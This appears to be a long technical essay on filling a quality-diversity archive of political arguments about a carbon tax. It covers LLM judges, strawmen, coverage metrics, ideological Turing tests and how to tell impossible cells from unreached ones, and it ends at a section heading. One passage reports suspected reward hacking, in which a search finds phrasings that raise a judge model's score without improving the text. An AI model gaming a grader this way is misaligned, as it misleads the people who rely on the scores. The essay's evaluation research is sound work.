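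So larger models can still fall back on stereotypes. But a Republican hostile to Democrats is a common combination, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a prompt explicitly asks for an unusual one. GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and none of these studies tests unusual combinations on a current frontier model, so the present size of the gap is unknown.

Newer models follow instructions better, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap. However, GPT-3.5 followed instructions perfectly for common political personas and still lost 16.5 points on unusual ones. Results from one model also may not carry over to another. Zhou and colleagues took the pattern of how training had changed persona effects in one model, rescaled it to fit another model, and used it to predict the changes there. In 40 of 42 such transfers, this predicted worse than multiplying every effect by the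 same number.

Multiple-choice tests can't replace a writing test. Liu and colleagues asked each model the original survey questions and recorded which of two opposing stances it chose. The chosen stance was also the one the model wrote for more reliably 51.5% of the time, about what chance would produce. Testing whether a model can write a case for a carbon tax that appeals to loyalty therefore requires asking it for one several times and comparing the results with its attempts at a common combination.

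## How do strawmen and incoherent answers come to fill a cell?

When a language model can't write a good answer for an unusual cell, the program may well store a bad one there. The standard search loop stores any text in an empty cell. The judge model may then fail to detect that the text is incoherent or a strawman (a weak version of a position, which the position's informed supporters would not accept as theirs). The archive then looks complete even though some of its answers are useless.

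### The first answer in an empty cell

One test in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* called for stories about a spy and a politician. The best story that a simpler method found for one cell had no spy in it. The judge gave the story a low score, but it still filled the cell.

Strawmen and incoherent answers raise a program's score on the usual measures of success. Coverage, the share of cells filled, rises as much for a bad answer as for a good one. Suppose a program writes decent answers for the 45 common cells of the carbon-tax grid but can't for the 30 unusual ones, which it leaves empty. Filling 15 of those with strawmen would raise its coverage from 60% to 80%.

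Adding up the quality scores only partly corrects for weak answers. In the poetry test, GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10, so filling an empty cell with a poem rated 2 added two points to the total, while improving a poem from 8 to 9 added one. The method's total of 130 could have come from 13 poems rated 10 and 12 empty cells, or from 25 poems averaging 5.2.

A bad answer stays in its cell until a better one replaces it. Few new answers fit an unusual cell, so a bad one can stay there for a long time. Meanwhile, the program picks filled cells at random and copies their answers as starting points for new ones, so it copies a strawman as often as the best answer in the archive.

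A minimum quality score would keep some of these answers out. Bradley and colleagues mention constraints on new texts only in passing. A minimum might also exclude weak answers that are one edit away from good ones. A program could instead keep weak answers as starting points and leave them out of the coverage figure. Either way, the minimum works only if the judge gives bad answers low scores.

### How the judge lets them through

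GPT-4 had to choose which of five genres each poem was "closest to", so even a free-verse poem would be labeled as one of the five, such as a haiku or a hymn. A judge that must choose one of five moral foundations would likewise assign one to "We should raise the tax because it's the right thing to do", even though that sentence appeals to none in particular.

Two readers checked each text in the paper's opinion and story tests, and they could choose a third category when neither label fitted. They chose the same category 73% of the time, and the model agreed with any one reader equally often. When both readers chose the same label, excluding the third category, the model agreed with them 95% of the time. So the disagreement was mostly over texts that didn't clearly fit either label, and forcing a label hides how many of those there are.

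Such mistakes matter most in rare cells. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 answers belong in a cell, and that the judge puts all of them there along with 2% of the others. The cell then receives 199 misplaced answers as well as the 50 that belong, and the program keeps whichever scores highest. A "none of these" option should reduce the errors, and it would also be useful for stance. Liu and colleagues made their judge choose between a stance and its opposite, and many of its disagreements with human readers were about statements only weakly related to either.

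Judges can also be too lenient with answers that sound helpful. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded pairs of answers for even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but never did what the prompt asked.

The quality score has a different problem at the top of its scale. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, human ratings rose with the judge's scores over most of the range, but the two were no longer correlated among texts scoring between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the search finds phrasings that raise the score without improving the text. Part of the drop may be statistical, because scores in this range barely vary and two readers of the same text differed by an average of 0.9 points out of 5. Either way, the search will replace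 an answer that scores 0.996 with one that scores 0.998, although a difference at that level is not evidence of better quality.

Results were worse with a cruder judge, which compared a numerical summary of each text's meaning with that of a description instead of asking a model a question. In four versions of the search that used this judge, readers gave the texts average ratings of 1.3 to 2.3 out of 5, compared with 1.7 to 4.3 in the matching versions that asked a model. Each average covers only five texts.

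Bradley and colleagues propose using several judges, in the hope that they have different blind spots. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used a panel of three models to rate stance. On 100 responses, the panel's average correlated with human ratings at 0.63, so the two shared about 40% of their variance. That may be enough to compare large groups of answers, but it is a weak basis for choosing a single answer to represent a cell.

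### Three answers for one cell

Take the cell for answers that support the tax, appeal to authority and keep a measured tone. The first candidate is about obeying the law:

> Yes, by a modest amount. A society holds together because people respect its laws, including the ones they dislike. Parliament made the carbon tax law, and citizens have a duty to pay it. The rate should therefore go up.

Another is about obeying officials:

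> Yes, the tax should rise by a modest amount. Most people can't be trusted to decide how to heat a house or what to drive. Officials know better, and it is our place to do as they say. A higher tax would teach people to obey.

The last is about a treaty:

> Yes, by a modest amount. Our government signed a treaty to cut emissions and parliament ratified it, but at the current rate we will miss the target. The state can't expect citizens to respect the law if it ignores its own commitments. Raising a tax it already collects is an orderly way to meet them.

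All three answers take the stance this cell calls for, focus mostly on authority and have a calm tone, so a judge that checked only stance, value and tone would put them all in the cell, even though only the treaty answer belongs there.

The law answer is incoherent because a duty to pay the tax applies whatever the rate, so that duty is no reason to raise the tax. The answer would read just as well if its last sentence said that the rate should stay where it is. The officials answer is more coherent, because someone who thought that people needed lessons in obedience would have a reason to raise the tax. But it is a strawman, because most informed supporters would reject the idea that the tax is a lesson in obedience, since a tax, unlike a ban, leaves people to decide how to heat their homes.

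The treaty answer depends on claims an opponent could dispute, such as that the country will miss its target or that a higher rate would cut emissions. But if those claims are true, they are a reason to raise the rate and not merely to respect it.

### Does the argument need its value?

One way to catch the law answer is to remove "Yes" and the last sentence, which state its conclusion, and ask the judge whether the rest favours a higher rate, a lower one, or neither. The judge should answer "neither".

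This test has two weaknesses. Most real arguments leave steps unstated, and the treaty answer never states that a higher tax would reduce emissions. A strict judge would reject it, while a generous one could supply a missing step for almost any answer. The judge may also guess the stance from the value alone. If it associates authority with the political right, it could guess that the treaty answer opposes the tax and reject it for being unusual.

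Another test is to remove the value language and see whether the argument changes. "Out of respect for our institutions, we should tax carbon more, because heatwaves kill the old and the sick" makes the same argument from care without its opening phrase, so the respect for institutions adds nothing to the argument. By contrast, removing the treaty and the state's undertakings from the treaty answer leaves no reason to care about the target.

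It isn't always clear what to remove, since "treaty" is both a fact and an appeal to legitimate order. The removal test also doesn't detect strawmen such as the officials answer, which relies completely on obedience. The table shows the result each answer should get on these tests and on another test, asking supporters of the tax whether they accept the answer.

| Answer | Does the reason support the conclusion? | Does removing the value language change the argument? | Would supporters accept it? |
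|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Officials | Yes, if one accepts its premises | Yes | No |
| Treaty | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Care with "respect for our institutions" added | Yes | No | Probably |

Supporters might let the law answer through because they agree with its conclusion and with each sentence before it.

### Measuring caricature

A program can look for one kind of strawman without human raters. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as a text that exaggerates what sets a persona apart and neglects the topic. To measure it, they had GPT-4 write 100 texts as a particular persona on a particular topic, such as a conservative posting about health. They compared these with texts on the same topic by "a person" and with texts by the same persona on no particular topic.

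The first measure, individuation, is how often a classifier can tell the persona's texts from those by "a person". A result of 0.5 is chance, and a persona that nobody can tell apart can't be a caricature. The second measure, exaggeration, needs an axis. One end represents the words typical of the persona when it has no topic, and the other represents the words typical of the topic when there is no persona. If $c$ is a set of texts' average similarity to the persona end of the axis, the score is

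$$\frac{c_{\text{persona and topic}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}{c_{\text{persona only}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}$$

A score of 0 means the persona writes about the topic like anyone else, and a score of 1 means it writes as if it had no topic. If the three averages were 0.1 for persona and topic, −0.2 for topic only and 0.4 for persona only, the score would be $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$.

The classifier told every persona apart better than chance, and in simulated interviews it was right more than 95% of the time for each one. Individuation therefore hardly helped to separate good texts from bad. Exaggeration varied more and was highest for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health. "Conservative" was among the five most exaggerated personas in both forum posts and interviews. On this evidence, a specific, disputed question, such as one about a carbon tax, should produce less caricature than a vague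 one.

One could apply the measure to an archive by replacing the persona with a value. The comparison texts would then be answers that support the tax without naming a value, and texts about authority that don't mention carbon. The officials answer would presumably score high, because it says little about emissions. But the treaty answer would also lean towards authority, as the cell requires, so the score is more useful for comparing candidates for the same cell than as a pass mark. Cheng and colleagues tested the measure on sets of 100 texts, whereas a cell holds only one. *Shachi* (2025) repeats the test with GPT-3.5, so it does not show how newer models would score.

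The measures also miss some stereotypes. GPT-4's texts for "a woman" scored low on exaggeration, but those written without a given topic included, for example, a delighted review of a vacuum cleaner.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measures caricature in survey answers by how much of the variation a single trait explains. In an American survey, people's political views explained about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60 to 69% in the models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation for people and up to 67% for models.

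If both traits were normally distributed, 10% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.32 and 60% to one of about 0.77. Each unusual quadrant would contain about 20% of people at the lower correlation and about 11% at the higher one. Xiao and colleagues found nearly the opposite in moral dilemmas, where a persona's politics explained almost nothing. The results may differ because gender roles are a political subject and most private quarrels are not, or because Xiao's personas had 26 competing attributes, which left each with less influence on the model. A carbon tax is probably more like gender roles than like a private quarrel.

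### Would supporters accept the answer as theirs?

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test on Econlib's blog (2011). In the version quoted in Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests*, he would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. The equivalent test for an archive is to mix its answers with answers from people who hold the position, and see whether others who hold it reject the archive's answers more often.

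Anthropic says it wants Claude to pass this test by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. But the company's published evaluation used models as graders, so it doesn't show whether people who hold those views would agree with the grades.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran the test with people who actually held each view. They asked 600 people in the United Kingdom for three reasons on each side of Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination or veganism. Another 1,200 people then rated how much they agreed with each reason, without knowing who had written it. An imitation passed if people on the imitated side rated it at least as high as that side's average rating of its own genuine reasons, rounded to a whole point. Between 54% and 71% of imitations passed, depending on the topic.

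The pass mark for an imitation can be very low. Non-vegans rated genuine arguments against veganism at only 4.49 out of 7, so an imitation needed only a 4, "neither agree nor disagree", to pass. By that standard 71% of vegans' imitations passed, but only 32% were rated "agree" or "strongly agree". Non-vegans agreed slightly more with arguments for veganism (4.55), so agreeing with a reason is different from recognising it as one's own. It may be better for an archive to ask raters "Would you give this reason yourself?" than to ask whether they agree with it.

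Brand and colleagues also removed insults before anyone rated the reasons. One writer had described people who refuse vaccines as "idiots" who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw only a first-person statement of that expectation. Removing the insults made the test of reasons fair, but probably easier. In an archive where tone is an axis, the contempt should stay so that raters can object to it.

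Brand and colleagues found no evidence that people who spent more time reading about a topic, or discussing it with opponents, were more likely to pass when imitating the other side. Caplan had bet that such knowledge would help libertarians do better than liberals, because libertarians learn the liberal worldview in their training.

People who hold a stance also reject some genuine answers. Econlib (2013) quotes the psychologist Clark McCauley on a 1972 experiment in which students for and against the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. The war's supporters rejected 16 of 40 pro-war statements by opponents and 11 of 40 by fellow supporters as too extreme. Opponents rejected 9 of 40 anti-war statements by supporters and 8 of 40 by fellow opponents. So if one supporter of the carbon tax rejects the officials answer, that proves little. Several readers would have to reject it more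 often than they reject real answers.

In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, partisans wrote 100-word statements as members of their own party or the other one, and both parties' impressions were convincing. The writers may have been good, or the readers may have been bad at spotting fakes. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) raises the same ambiguity about an ordinary Turing test in Finnish, in which the judges' final verdicts on a language model were right in 17 of 36 games and wrong in 16. A test for an archive should therefore include some deliberate strawmen, to check that the readers notice them.

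### Why outsiders are poor judges

People have exaggerated ideas about what the other side values, so asking anyone who was available would be easier but less reliable. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) studied the 2,212 people who had answered for themselves in the second of the four original studies of moral foundations. Many also filled in the questionnaire as they thought a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. The table compares these guesses with the real average ratings of how relevant each foundation is to moral judgement.

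| Foundation | Guess for liberals | Actual liberals | Guess for conservatives | Actual conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.77 | 4.00 | 2.46 | 3.43 |
| Fairness | 3.87 | 3.78 | 2.29 | 3.11 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 2.60 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Authority | 2.36 | 2.44 | 3.41 | 2.88 |
| Purity | 2.06 | 2.33 | 3.38 | 3.02 |

People guessed correctly which side scored higher on each foundation, but they overestimated the gap. Over these five scores and five more from the moral statements, the average guessed gap was 1.41 points and the real gap was 0.57. Even people at the two political extremes differed by only 0.98. The guesses came from visitors to a research website, but the exaggeration also appeared when the researchers compared the guesses with a representative national sample.

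People erred most about how much conservatives value care and fairness. An outsider might therefore reject a sincere opponent of the tax who worries about cold houses, and accept a strawman who cares only about obeying the rules. The risk seems smaller for the treaty answer, because people underestimated the relevance of authority to liberals by just 0.08 points, though the gap was 0.34 points on the moral statements.

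People made similar mistakes about their own side. Liberals underestimated how much other liberals value loyalty, authority and purity by 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for conservatives judging liberals. Conservatives underestimated how much other conservatives value care and fairness. So a supporter of the tax can answer "Could you give this reason?" better than "Is this what supporters typically think?"

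### Who can judge a combination with few holders?

Small groups can be recruited. Brand and colleagues recruited 200 vegans and 200 people opposed to Covid-19 vaccines to rate arguments, through an online platform that prescreens participants. Combinations of a stance and a value can be even rarer. If only about 1.4% of people are both far to the left and strongly committed to authority, as the survey correlations imply, finding ten of them would mean screening about 700.

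Readers don't have to be so unusual to judge the treaty answer, however. Anyone who supports the tax partly because governments should keep their treaties is qualified, whatever their general politics. A survey could find these people by asking the tax's supporters to rank several reasons, including that one.

People who hold an unusual combination of views may not be the ones who argue about climate policy most. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) draws on older public opinion research, according to which politically attentive people tend to adopt their party's views as a package, while inattentive people form opinions issue by issue. A panel of activists could therefore include fewer people with an unusual combination than a panel of ordinary voters. But people who rarely follow politics may not know whether an answer is factually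 correct.

If too few holders can be found, two groups can judge the answers instead. Supporters of the tax can say whether someone on their side could honestly give the reason, and people who put authority first can say whether the answer appeals to authority as they understand it. Both groups could accept an answer that nobody holds. Supporters might also reject a sincere answer because it doesn't fit their idea of their own side, so the panel should also rate a few answers by real holders.

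Asking a language model to play the missing holders would be cheaper but circular, because a model that exaggerates how far politics determines opinion is likely to have a stereotyped idea of what a supporter of the tax would accept. Judging answers by how believable they seem is no substitute either. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience of, and few readers have met many people with a rare combination of views.

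## How can one tell an impossible cell from one the search has not reached?

A minimum quality score keeps strawmen out of an archive but also leaves more cells empty, and one can't tell why a cell is empty just from seeing that it is. Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons. There may be no solution that belongs in the cell, just as physical laws rule out robots of certain heights and weights, in which case the cell is impossible. Or a solution may exist that the search has failed to produce, in which case the cell is unreached.

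Researchers can easily mistake an unreached cell for an impossible one. In 2013, Clune and colleagues evolved simulated robots from soft and stiff materials. The robots rarely contained the stiff, bone-like material, although the team tried many settings to encourage it. When Mouret and Clune later made the share of bone an axis of the grid, their program found moving robots at many levels of bone. The bonier robots were generally slower, which may be why a search for speed alone had missed them.

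### Four causes of an empty cell

For written answers, it helps to split the two reasons into four causes:

- The definitions of the axes exclude every answer.
- The definitions allow an answer, but no sensible one exists, so anything that fits is incoherent or a strawman.
- The generator doesn't write a suitable answer because it can't, because it refuses, or because it has had too few attempts.
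- The generator writes a suitable answer, but the judge model puts it in another cell.

A cell is strictly impossible only if its definitions contradict each other. A cell with no sensible answer can still be filled with a bad one, but a program that accepts only good answers will never fill it.

Most of a grid can be empty because the search made too few attempts. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that designs the inputs and rewards for other learning programs. Each run evaluated 30 candidates and typically filled 15 to 20 cells. One axis of the grid has about ten bins. If the other also has ten, 30 candidates can fill at most 30 of the 100 cells, so at least 70 must stay empty.

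It is hardest to establish that no sensible answer exists, because the next person to try may think of one. Take opposition to the carbon tax on grounds of purity, where "against" means leaving the rate alone. The usual objection is that a price lets money excuse the fouling. But the existing rate does that too, so the objection seems to call for scrapping the tax, and the "against" cell appears to have no sensible answer. Then someone writes:

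> No, because a higher price would make fouling the air look even more like an ordinary purchase. Scrapping the tax would be worse, because we'd be treating the air as worthless. The government should keep the current rate and ban the dirtiest fuels outright.

This answer rests on purity and gives a reason against moving the rate in either direction.

### Shares that can't add up

Contradictory definitions are much easier to prove. Suppose a grid has two axes, the share of an answer devoted to care and the share devoted to loyalty, and each axis has five equal bins. The two shares can't add up to more than 100%, which limits the cells an answer can occupy:

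| Loyalty share | Care 0–20% | Care 20–40% | Care 40–60% | Care 60–80% | Care 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | Possible | One point | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 60–80% | Possible | Possible | One point | Impossible | Impossible |
| 40–60% | Possible | Possible | Possible | One point | Impossible |
| 20–40% | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | One point |
| 0–20% | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

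Six of the 25 cells are impossible. In the cell for 60–80% care and 60–80% loyalty, for example, an answer's percentages would add up to at least 120%.

An answer can reach each of four more cells at only one point. To reach the cell for 40–60% care and 60–80% loyalty, it must be exactly 40% care and 60% loyalty, which leaves no share for any other value. If shares are measured by counting sentences, an answer with two sentences on care and three on loyalty would qualify, but no seven-sentence answer could. If a share on the edge between two bins, such as exactly 40%, belongs to the lower bin, these four cells are also impossible.

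The other 15 cells make up 60% of the grid, so filling all of them would give a coverage of only 60%. Real answers can fill even fewer cells. If at least a third of every answer goes to facts and concessions, care and loyalty can add up to at most two-thirds, which leaves only ten possible cells.

The carbon-tax grid avoids this problem because it has a single axis for value, and each answer has one main value.

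### Six steps, roughly from cheap to expensive

For any empty cell, one can test the causes in this order:

| Step | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the definitions | The definitions don't exclude the cell | The cell is impossible, and testing can stop |
| 2. Give the judge human-written examples | The judge can recognise the combination | The judge needs repair before the next step |
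| 3. Prompt for the cell directly | The generator can write for the cell | The generator may still manage with a starting text |
| 4. Rewrite answers from adjacent cells | The generator can write for the cell with help | This generator probably can't or won't |
| 5. Change the generator | The first generator was the cause | Other models may share the weakness |
| 6. Ask human writers | A sensible answer exists | There may be no sensible answer |

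In steps 3 to 6, an attempt succeeds if it produces a text that the judge puts in the cell and that passes the tests for incoherence and strawmen. One such text ends the inquiry, because it shows that the definitions allow an answer, that a sensible one exists, and that the judge can recognise it. A failure is less conclusive, since the next attempt might succeed.

### The definitions and the judge

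One can check the definitions of numerical axes with arithmetic. For categorical axes, one can compare the two definitions and look for a requirement in one that contradicts the other.

Moussa and colleagues use a language model to make a related decision. Before their program chooses a target, the model selects the approaches that apply to the database question, and the program aims only at those. This avoids attempts on impossible targets, but if the model wrongly excludes an approach, the program never aims at a target it could have reached. The risk would be greater with moral arguments, because models sometimes reject an unusual combination because of a stereotype.

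The judge comes next because every later step relies on it. The experiments on moral reframing produced no text for the cell that is strongly in favour of the tax, appeals to purity and sounds tentative, but it isn't hard to write one:

> I may be wrong about the figure, but I think the tax has to rise steeply. We were given clean air, and it troubles me that we foul it as if it were ours to spoil. If the charge is small, we might only be paying for permission to keep polluting.

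A judge that mistook the hedging for weak support would label this answer "for", and the correct cell would stay empty no matter what the generator wrote. If the judge labels the answer correctly and readers find it sensible, the generator is the only remaining possible cause of the empty cell.

If nobody can think of an example for the cell, a text on another question can at least test the judge. A patriotic case for same-sex marriage, for example, would show whether the judge accepts loyalty as a reason for a position associated with the left, but not whether a patriotic case for the carbon tax exists.

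The poetry test in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* shows why it is worth testing the judge separately. GPT-4 both wrote and labelled the poems, and its labels didn't always match the requested genre and tone. It labelled several poems as hymns when the request was for a limerick. These poems had more than one five-line verse, where a limerick has only one, and the later verses contained religious imagery. Either GPT-4 wrote bad limericks or it labelled them badly. Having it label an ordinary limerick by a human writer would help to show which, because if it called that a hymn too, the judge would be at fault.

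### Asking for the cell by name

The limerick cells that stayed empty in the poetry test were possible to fill, but the search had not reached them. The program had asked GPT-4 for a different genre and tone without naming either, and Bradley and colleagues explain that a model cannot easily determine which categories the grid contains unless the prompt mentions them. Once each request named its target, the program covered all 25 cells "quite easily" with the same axis definitions.

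With an older version of GPT-4, the program left three cells empty even when it named the target. These cells can't have been impossible either, since the newer version filled them. But GPT-4 was both the generator and the judge, so the comparison doesn't show whether the generating or the judging had improved.

Choosing targets at random wastes requests on cells that already have good answers. Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024), in *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, propose asking for empty cells first. Their prompt lists some stored solutions, each with its quality, its position on the axes and the numbers that define it. The last line gives the position of an empty cell and a quality about 20% above the best one listed, and the model completes the line with new numbers. Ordering the examples from the furthest from the target to the nearest worked most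 consistently.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on mathematical functions and robot control, where it usually did better than MAP-Elites, especially at finding high-quality solutions. They varied the format, order and number of the examples, but didn't compare asking for empty cells first with choosing targets at random, so we don't know how much that rule helps. Both tests used numbers, and the method may behave differently with prose.

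Impossible cells are a problem for this rule. The program targets only empty cells until there are fewer of them than answers in a batch (ten in these tests), and then chooses targets from the whole grid. Suppose the carbon-tax grid had ten impossible cells because "strongly" meant "certain". The number of empty cells would never fall below ten, so once the possible cells were full, every request would target a cell that no answer can occupy. Answers in the possible cells would improve only when a request produced an answer outside its target cell.

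A limit on the number of attempts per cell would prevent this. Moussa and colleagues' program also favours approaches that the archive lacks, but it balances its attempts across targets and stops after a fixed budget. It more than doubled the number of cells filled by the initial sampling, so at least half of the cells it filled were empty after that sampling. Counting the attempts for each cell also gives a number $n$ of failures, which can be used to put an upper bound on the success rate.

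### Neighbouring answers, other models and people

If direct requests fail, the program can give the generator a text to start from. Every cell in the carbon-tax grid has ten neighbours that differ on only one axis: four in stance, four in value and two in tone. To get a measured loyalty answer in favour of the tax, the generator could start from the care answer in favour and replace the reason, or start from a loyalty answer against and replace the conclusion. I would try the care answer first, because a model that associates loyalty with opposition may leave the loyalty answer's conclusion against the tax.

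Some evidence supports starting close to the target. Mouret and Clune traced the origins of stored solutions in a test with small neural networks and found that most came from a parent in a nearby part of the grid. None of the solutions they sampled had a parent more than halfway across. But many of the best solutions came from a medium distance, so it makes sense to try more distant cells if the neighbours fail.

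In preliminary experiments with MAP-Elites, favouring parents next to empty cells did no better than choosing parents at random. This result may not apply to written answers, because MAP-Elites changed copies of the parents without aiming for a particular cell, whereas a language model can be told which cell to aim for.

A different generator may succeed where the first one failed, even if the two are closely related. Moussa and colleagues studied database questions for which their base model had found at least two correct strategies in 128 attempts. After reward training with any of four existing methods, the model produced only 30 to 39% of those strategies in another 128 attempts. Chance explains part of the loss. If the base model uses a strategy once in 128 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of missing that strategy in a second batch. But training with a method designed to preserve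 strategies kept 60 to 62% of them, so chance can't explain most of the difference between the methods.

For an archive, this suggests trying a model's base version as well as its instruction-tuned version. The base version may produce arguments that the tuned one no longer does, though it is harder to steer towards a particular cell. A model from another developer is also worth trying, particularly when the first one refuses.

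Human writers are the last resort because they are slow and expensive, but they provide the best evidence on whether a sensible answer exists. The instructions should name the stance, the value and the tone, because people seldom appeal to unusual values unprompted. Some of the writers should hold the stance themselves. It also helps to ask those who give up what stopped them. If several independently describe the same contradiction, that is better evidence of an impossible cell than a missing answer alone, and it may reveal a clash between definitions that the first step missed.

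### How much do sixty failures prove?

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true rate were above the bound, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more successes.

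| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$, so ten times as many failures lower it about tenfold, but it never reaches zero.

A few failed attempts are very weak evidence that a cell is impossible. In the poetry test, 200 requests spread at random over 25 cells gave each cell about eight attempts. If the run with the older GPT-4 was the same length, each of its three empty cells might have had a success rate of up to 31%. Likewise, if ten writers each try a cell once and all fail, as many as a quarter of similar writers might still succeed.

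The bound applies to the generator and the judge together. If the generator writes a suitable answer with probability $g$ and the judge accepts such an answer with probability $r$, then $p = gr$. If the judge accepts only one suitable answer in five, sixty failures would put $p$ below 4.9%, but $g$ could be as high as 24%. To estimate $r$, one can show the judge suitable answers written by people. If it rejects ten out of ten, $r$ could still be as high as 26%.

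The attempts also have to be independent. Attempts in an evolutionary loop are not, since each one copies a text that earlier attempts helped to select. Separate calls with the same prompt are independent, but the bound then covers only that prompt. If 60 attempts consist of six prompts used ten times each, and each prompt either always works or never does, they count as only six attempts, and the bound is 39%. With 60 differently worded prompts, the bound of 4.9% applies to the average success rate of prompts of that kind, which is usually more useful than a bound for a single prompt.

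Testing many cells makes it more likely that some cell will stay empty by chance. If each of the 30 unusual cells had a true success rate of 4.9%, one or two of them would probably still be empty after 60 attempts each. Replacing 0.05 in the formula with $0.05/30$ gives a bound that holds for all 30 cells together with 95% confidence. Sixty failures then give a bound of about 10%, and lowering it to 4.9% takes about 130 attempts per cell.

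No number of failed attempts shows that an answer doesn't exist. The trained models of Moussa and colleagues failed to find some strategies in 128 attempts, which puts their success rate for each below 2.3%, yet the base model had found each one within 128 attempts. A patriotic case for the tax might appear once in 10,000 attempts with one prompt and half the time with another.

### What other runs can add

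Coverage is most informative when it compares the filled cells with those that could be filled, but nobody knows in advance which cells those are. Mouret and Clune estimate the fillable set by pooling runs. They count every cell that any run of any algorithm has filled, and use that as the total:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cells filled by this run}}{\text{cells filled by at least one run}}$$

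Suppose three runs on the carbon tax fill 46, 48 and 50 cells, and together they fill 58 different ones. The best run then covers 86% of those 58 cells, compared with 67% of the full grid of 75. If a fourth run fills four new cells, the total becomes 62 and the 50-cell run's coverage falls to 81%, although that run has not changed. With only one run, coverage measured against the filled cells is always 100%.

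Pooling runs helps because their results differ by chance. With one earlier algorithm, results varied so much that Clune and other researchers had to merge 30 runs to get a good picture of the grid. Many cells that only one run has filled suggest that the search is incomplete. If only one run had filled 12 of the 58 cells in the example, another run would probably fill some new ones.

For written answers, the pooled total can also be too high, because a cell counts as fillable if any run put a text there, even a strawman or a text the judge misplaced. One should therefore remove texts that fail the quality tests before pooling the runs.

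The problem is more serious when all the runs share a generator. Suppose it always turns a request for loyalty-based support into an argument from care. The six cells for loyalty-based support would then be empty in every run and drop out of the total. A run that filled 66 of the other 69 cells would score 96% despite containing no loyalty-based support. More runs would only make the mistaken total look more certain. A shared judge that never recognises loyalty in supporting answers would have the same effect.

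Mouret and Clune pooled runs of different algorithms, which guards against the weaknesses of any one algorithm. But all their simulated soft robots came from the same scheme for turning a genetic description into a body, so any body the scheme couldn't produce would be missing from every run. For an archive of answers, the pool should include several generators, more than one judge and, ideally, texts by people. Models from different developers may still have learned from much of the same writing and lack the same arguments, so a few human-written answers may add more than answers from another model.

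## How can the axes be decorrelated, and what is lost?

Changing how the program measures and divides the answers can make the axes less correlated, and so can changing which answers the generator writes. Only the second approach can produce a missing answer. Better measurement still helps when the judge has put good answers in the wrong cells, but some changes to the grid hide a gap without filling it.

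| Remedy | What it changes | Entanglement it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine an axis | The question put to the judge | From definitions and the judge |
| Score a value relative to stance | The zero point of the scale | Differences in averages, from any source |
| Rotate and rescale | The axes themselves | Linear correlation, from any source |
| Divide only the occupied region | The cells | None, though the gaps disappear |
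| Correct the judge or generator | Labels or texts | From whichever one is corrected |
| Merge or drop an axis | The number of axes | Any, by no longer measuring it |

Researchers have tried two of these methods, using narrower axes and changing the generator, on political text, but apparently never for an archive. The evidence on the other methods comes from work on images, robots, news and film reviews, or from arithmetic alone.

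### Uncorrelated axes can still have empty cells

Suppose that all answers strongly for or against the tax appeal to loyalty, and no others do. If the five stances are equally common and numbered from −2 to 2, and each answer scores 1 for loyalty or 0 for any other value, the products of stance and loyalty are −2, 0, 0, 0 and 2. These add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. Yet only five of the ten combinations occur, and no mixed answer appeals to loyalty.

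Independence is a stricter condition than zero correlation. If stance and value are independent, every stance occurs with every value, in the same proportions throughout. But an archive doesn't need the proportions to match. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, propose a weaker condition. The support $\mathcal{S}$ of a distribution is the set of combinations with a probability above zero. It factorises when it contains every pairing of the values that occur separately:

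$$\mathcal{S}(p(s,v)) = \mathcal{S}(p(s)) \times \mathcal{S}(p(v))$$

In photographs, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background are strongly correlated. The support can still factorise, meaning that every animal can appear on every background, such as a cow on sand. For an archive, factorised support is a better target than independence, because a search can find rare answers but not impossible ones.

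Roth and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance to measure how far a dataset is from containing every pairing of its observed values. They find the distance from each pairing to the nearest real item, then take the largest of these distances. In the loyalty example it is 1, even though the correlation is zero, because the dataset has no mixed loyalty answer and the nearest real answer is one step away.

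With many factors, no dataset is large enough to contain every combination, so Roth and colleagues apply the measure to two factors at a time. When they used it to train image models, it improved the separation of factors by up to 61% over standard methods. But checking pairs isn't enough for an archive with three axes. For example, 25 answers could cover each pairing of stance and value once, with the tones distributed so that every stance and every value occurs in all three. Every pair of levels would be present, but 50 of the 75 cells would be empty, so a grid this small should be checked cell by cell.

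### Scoring the reason instead of the politics

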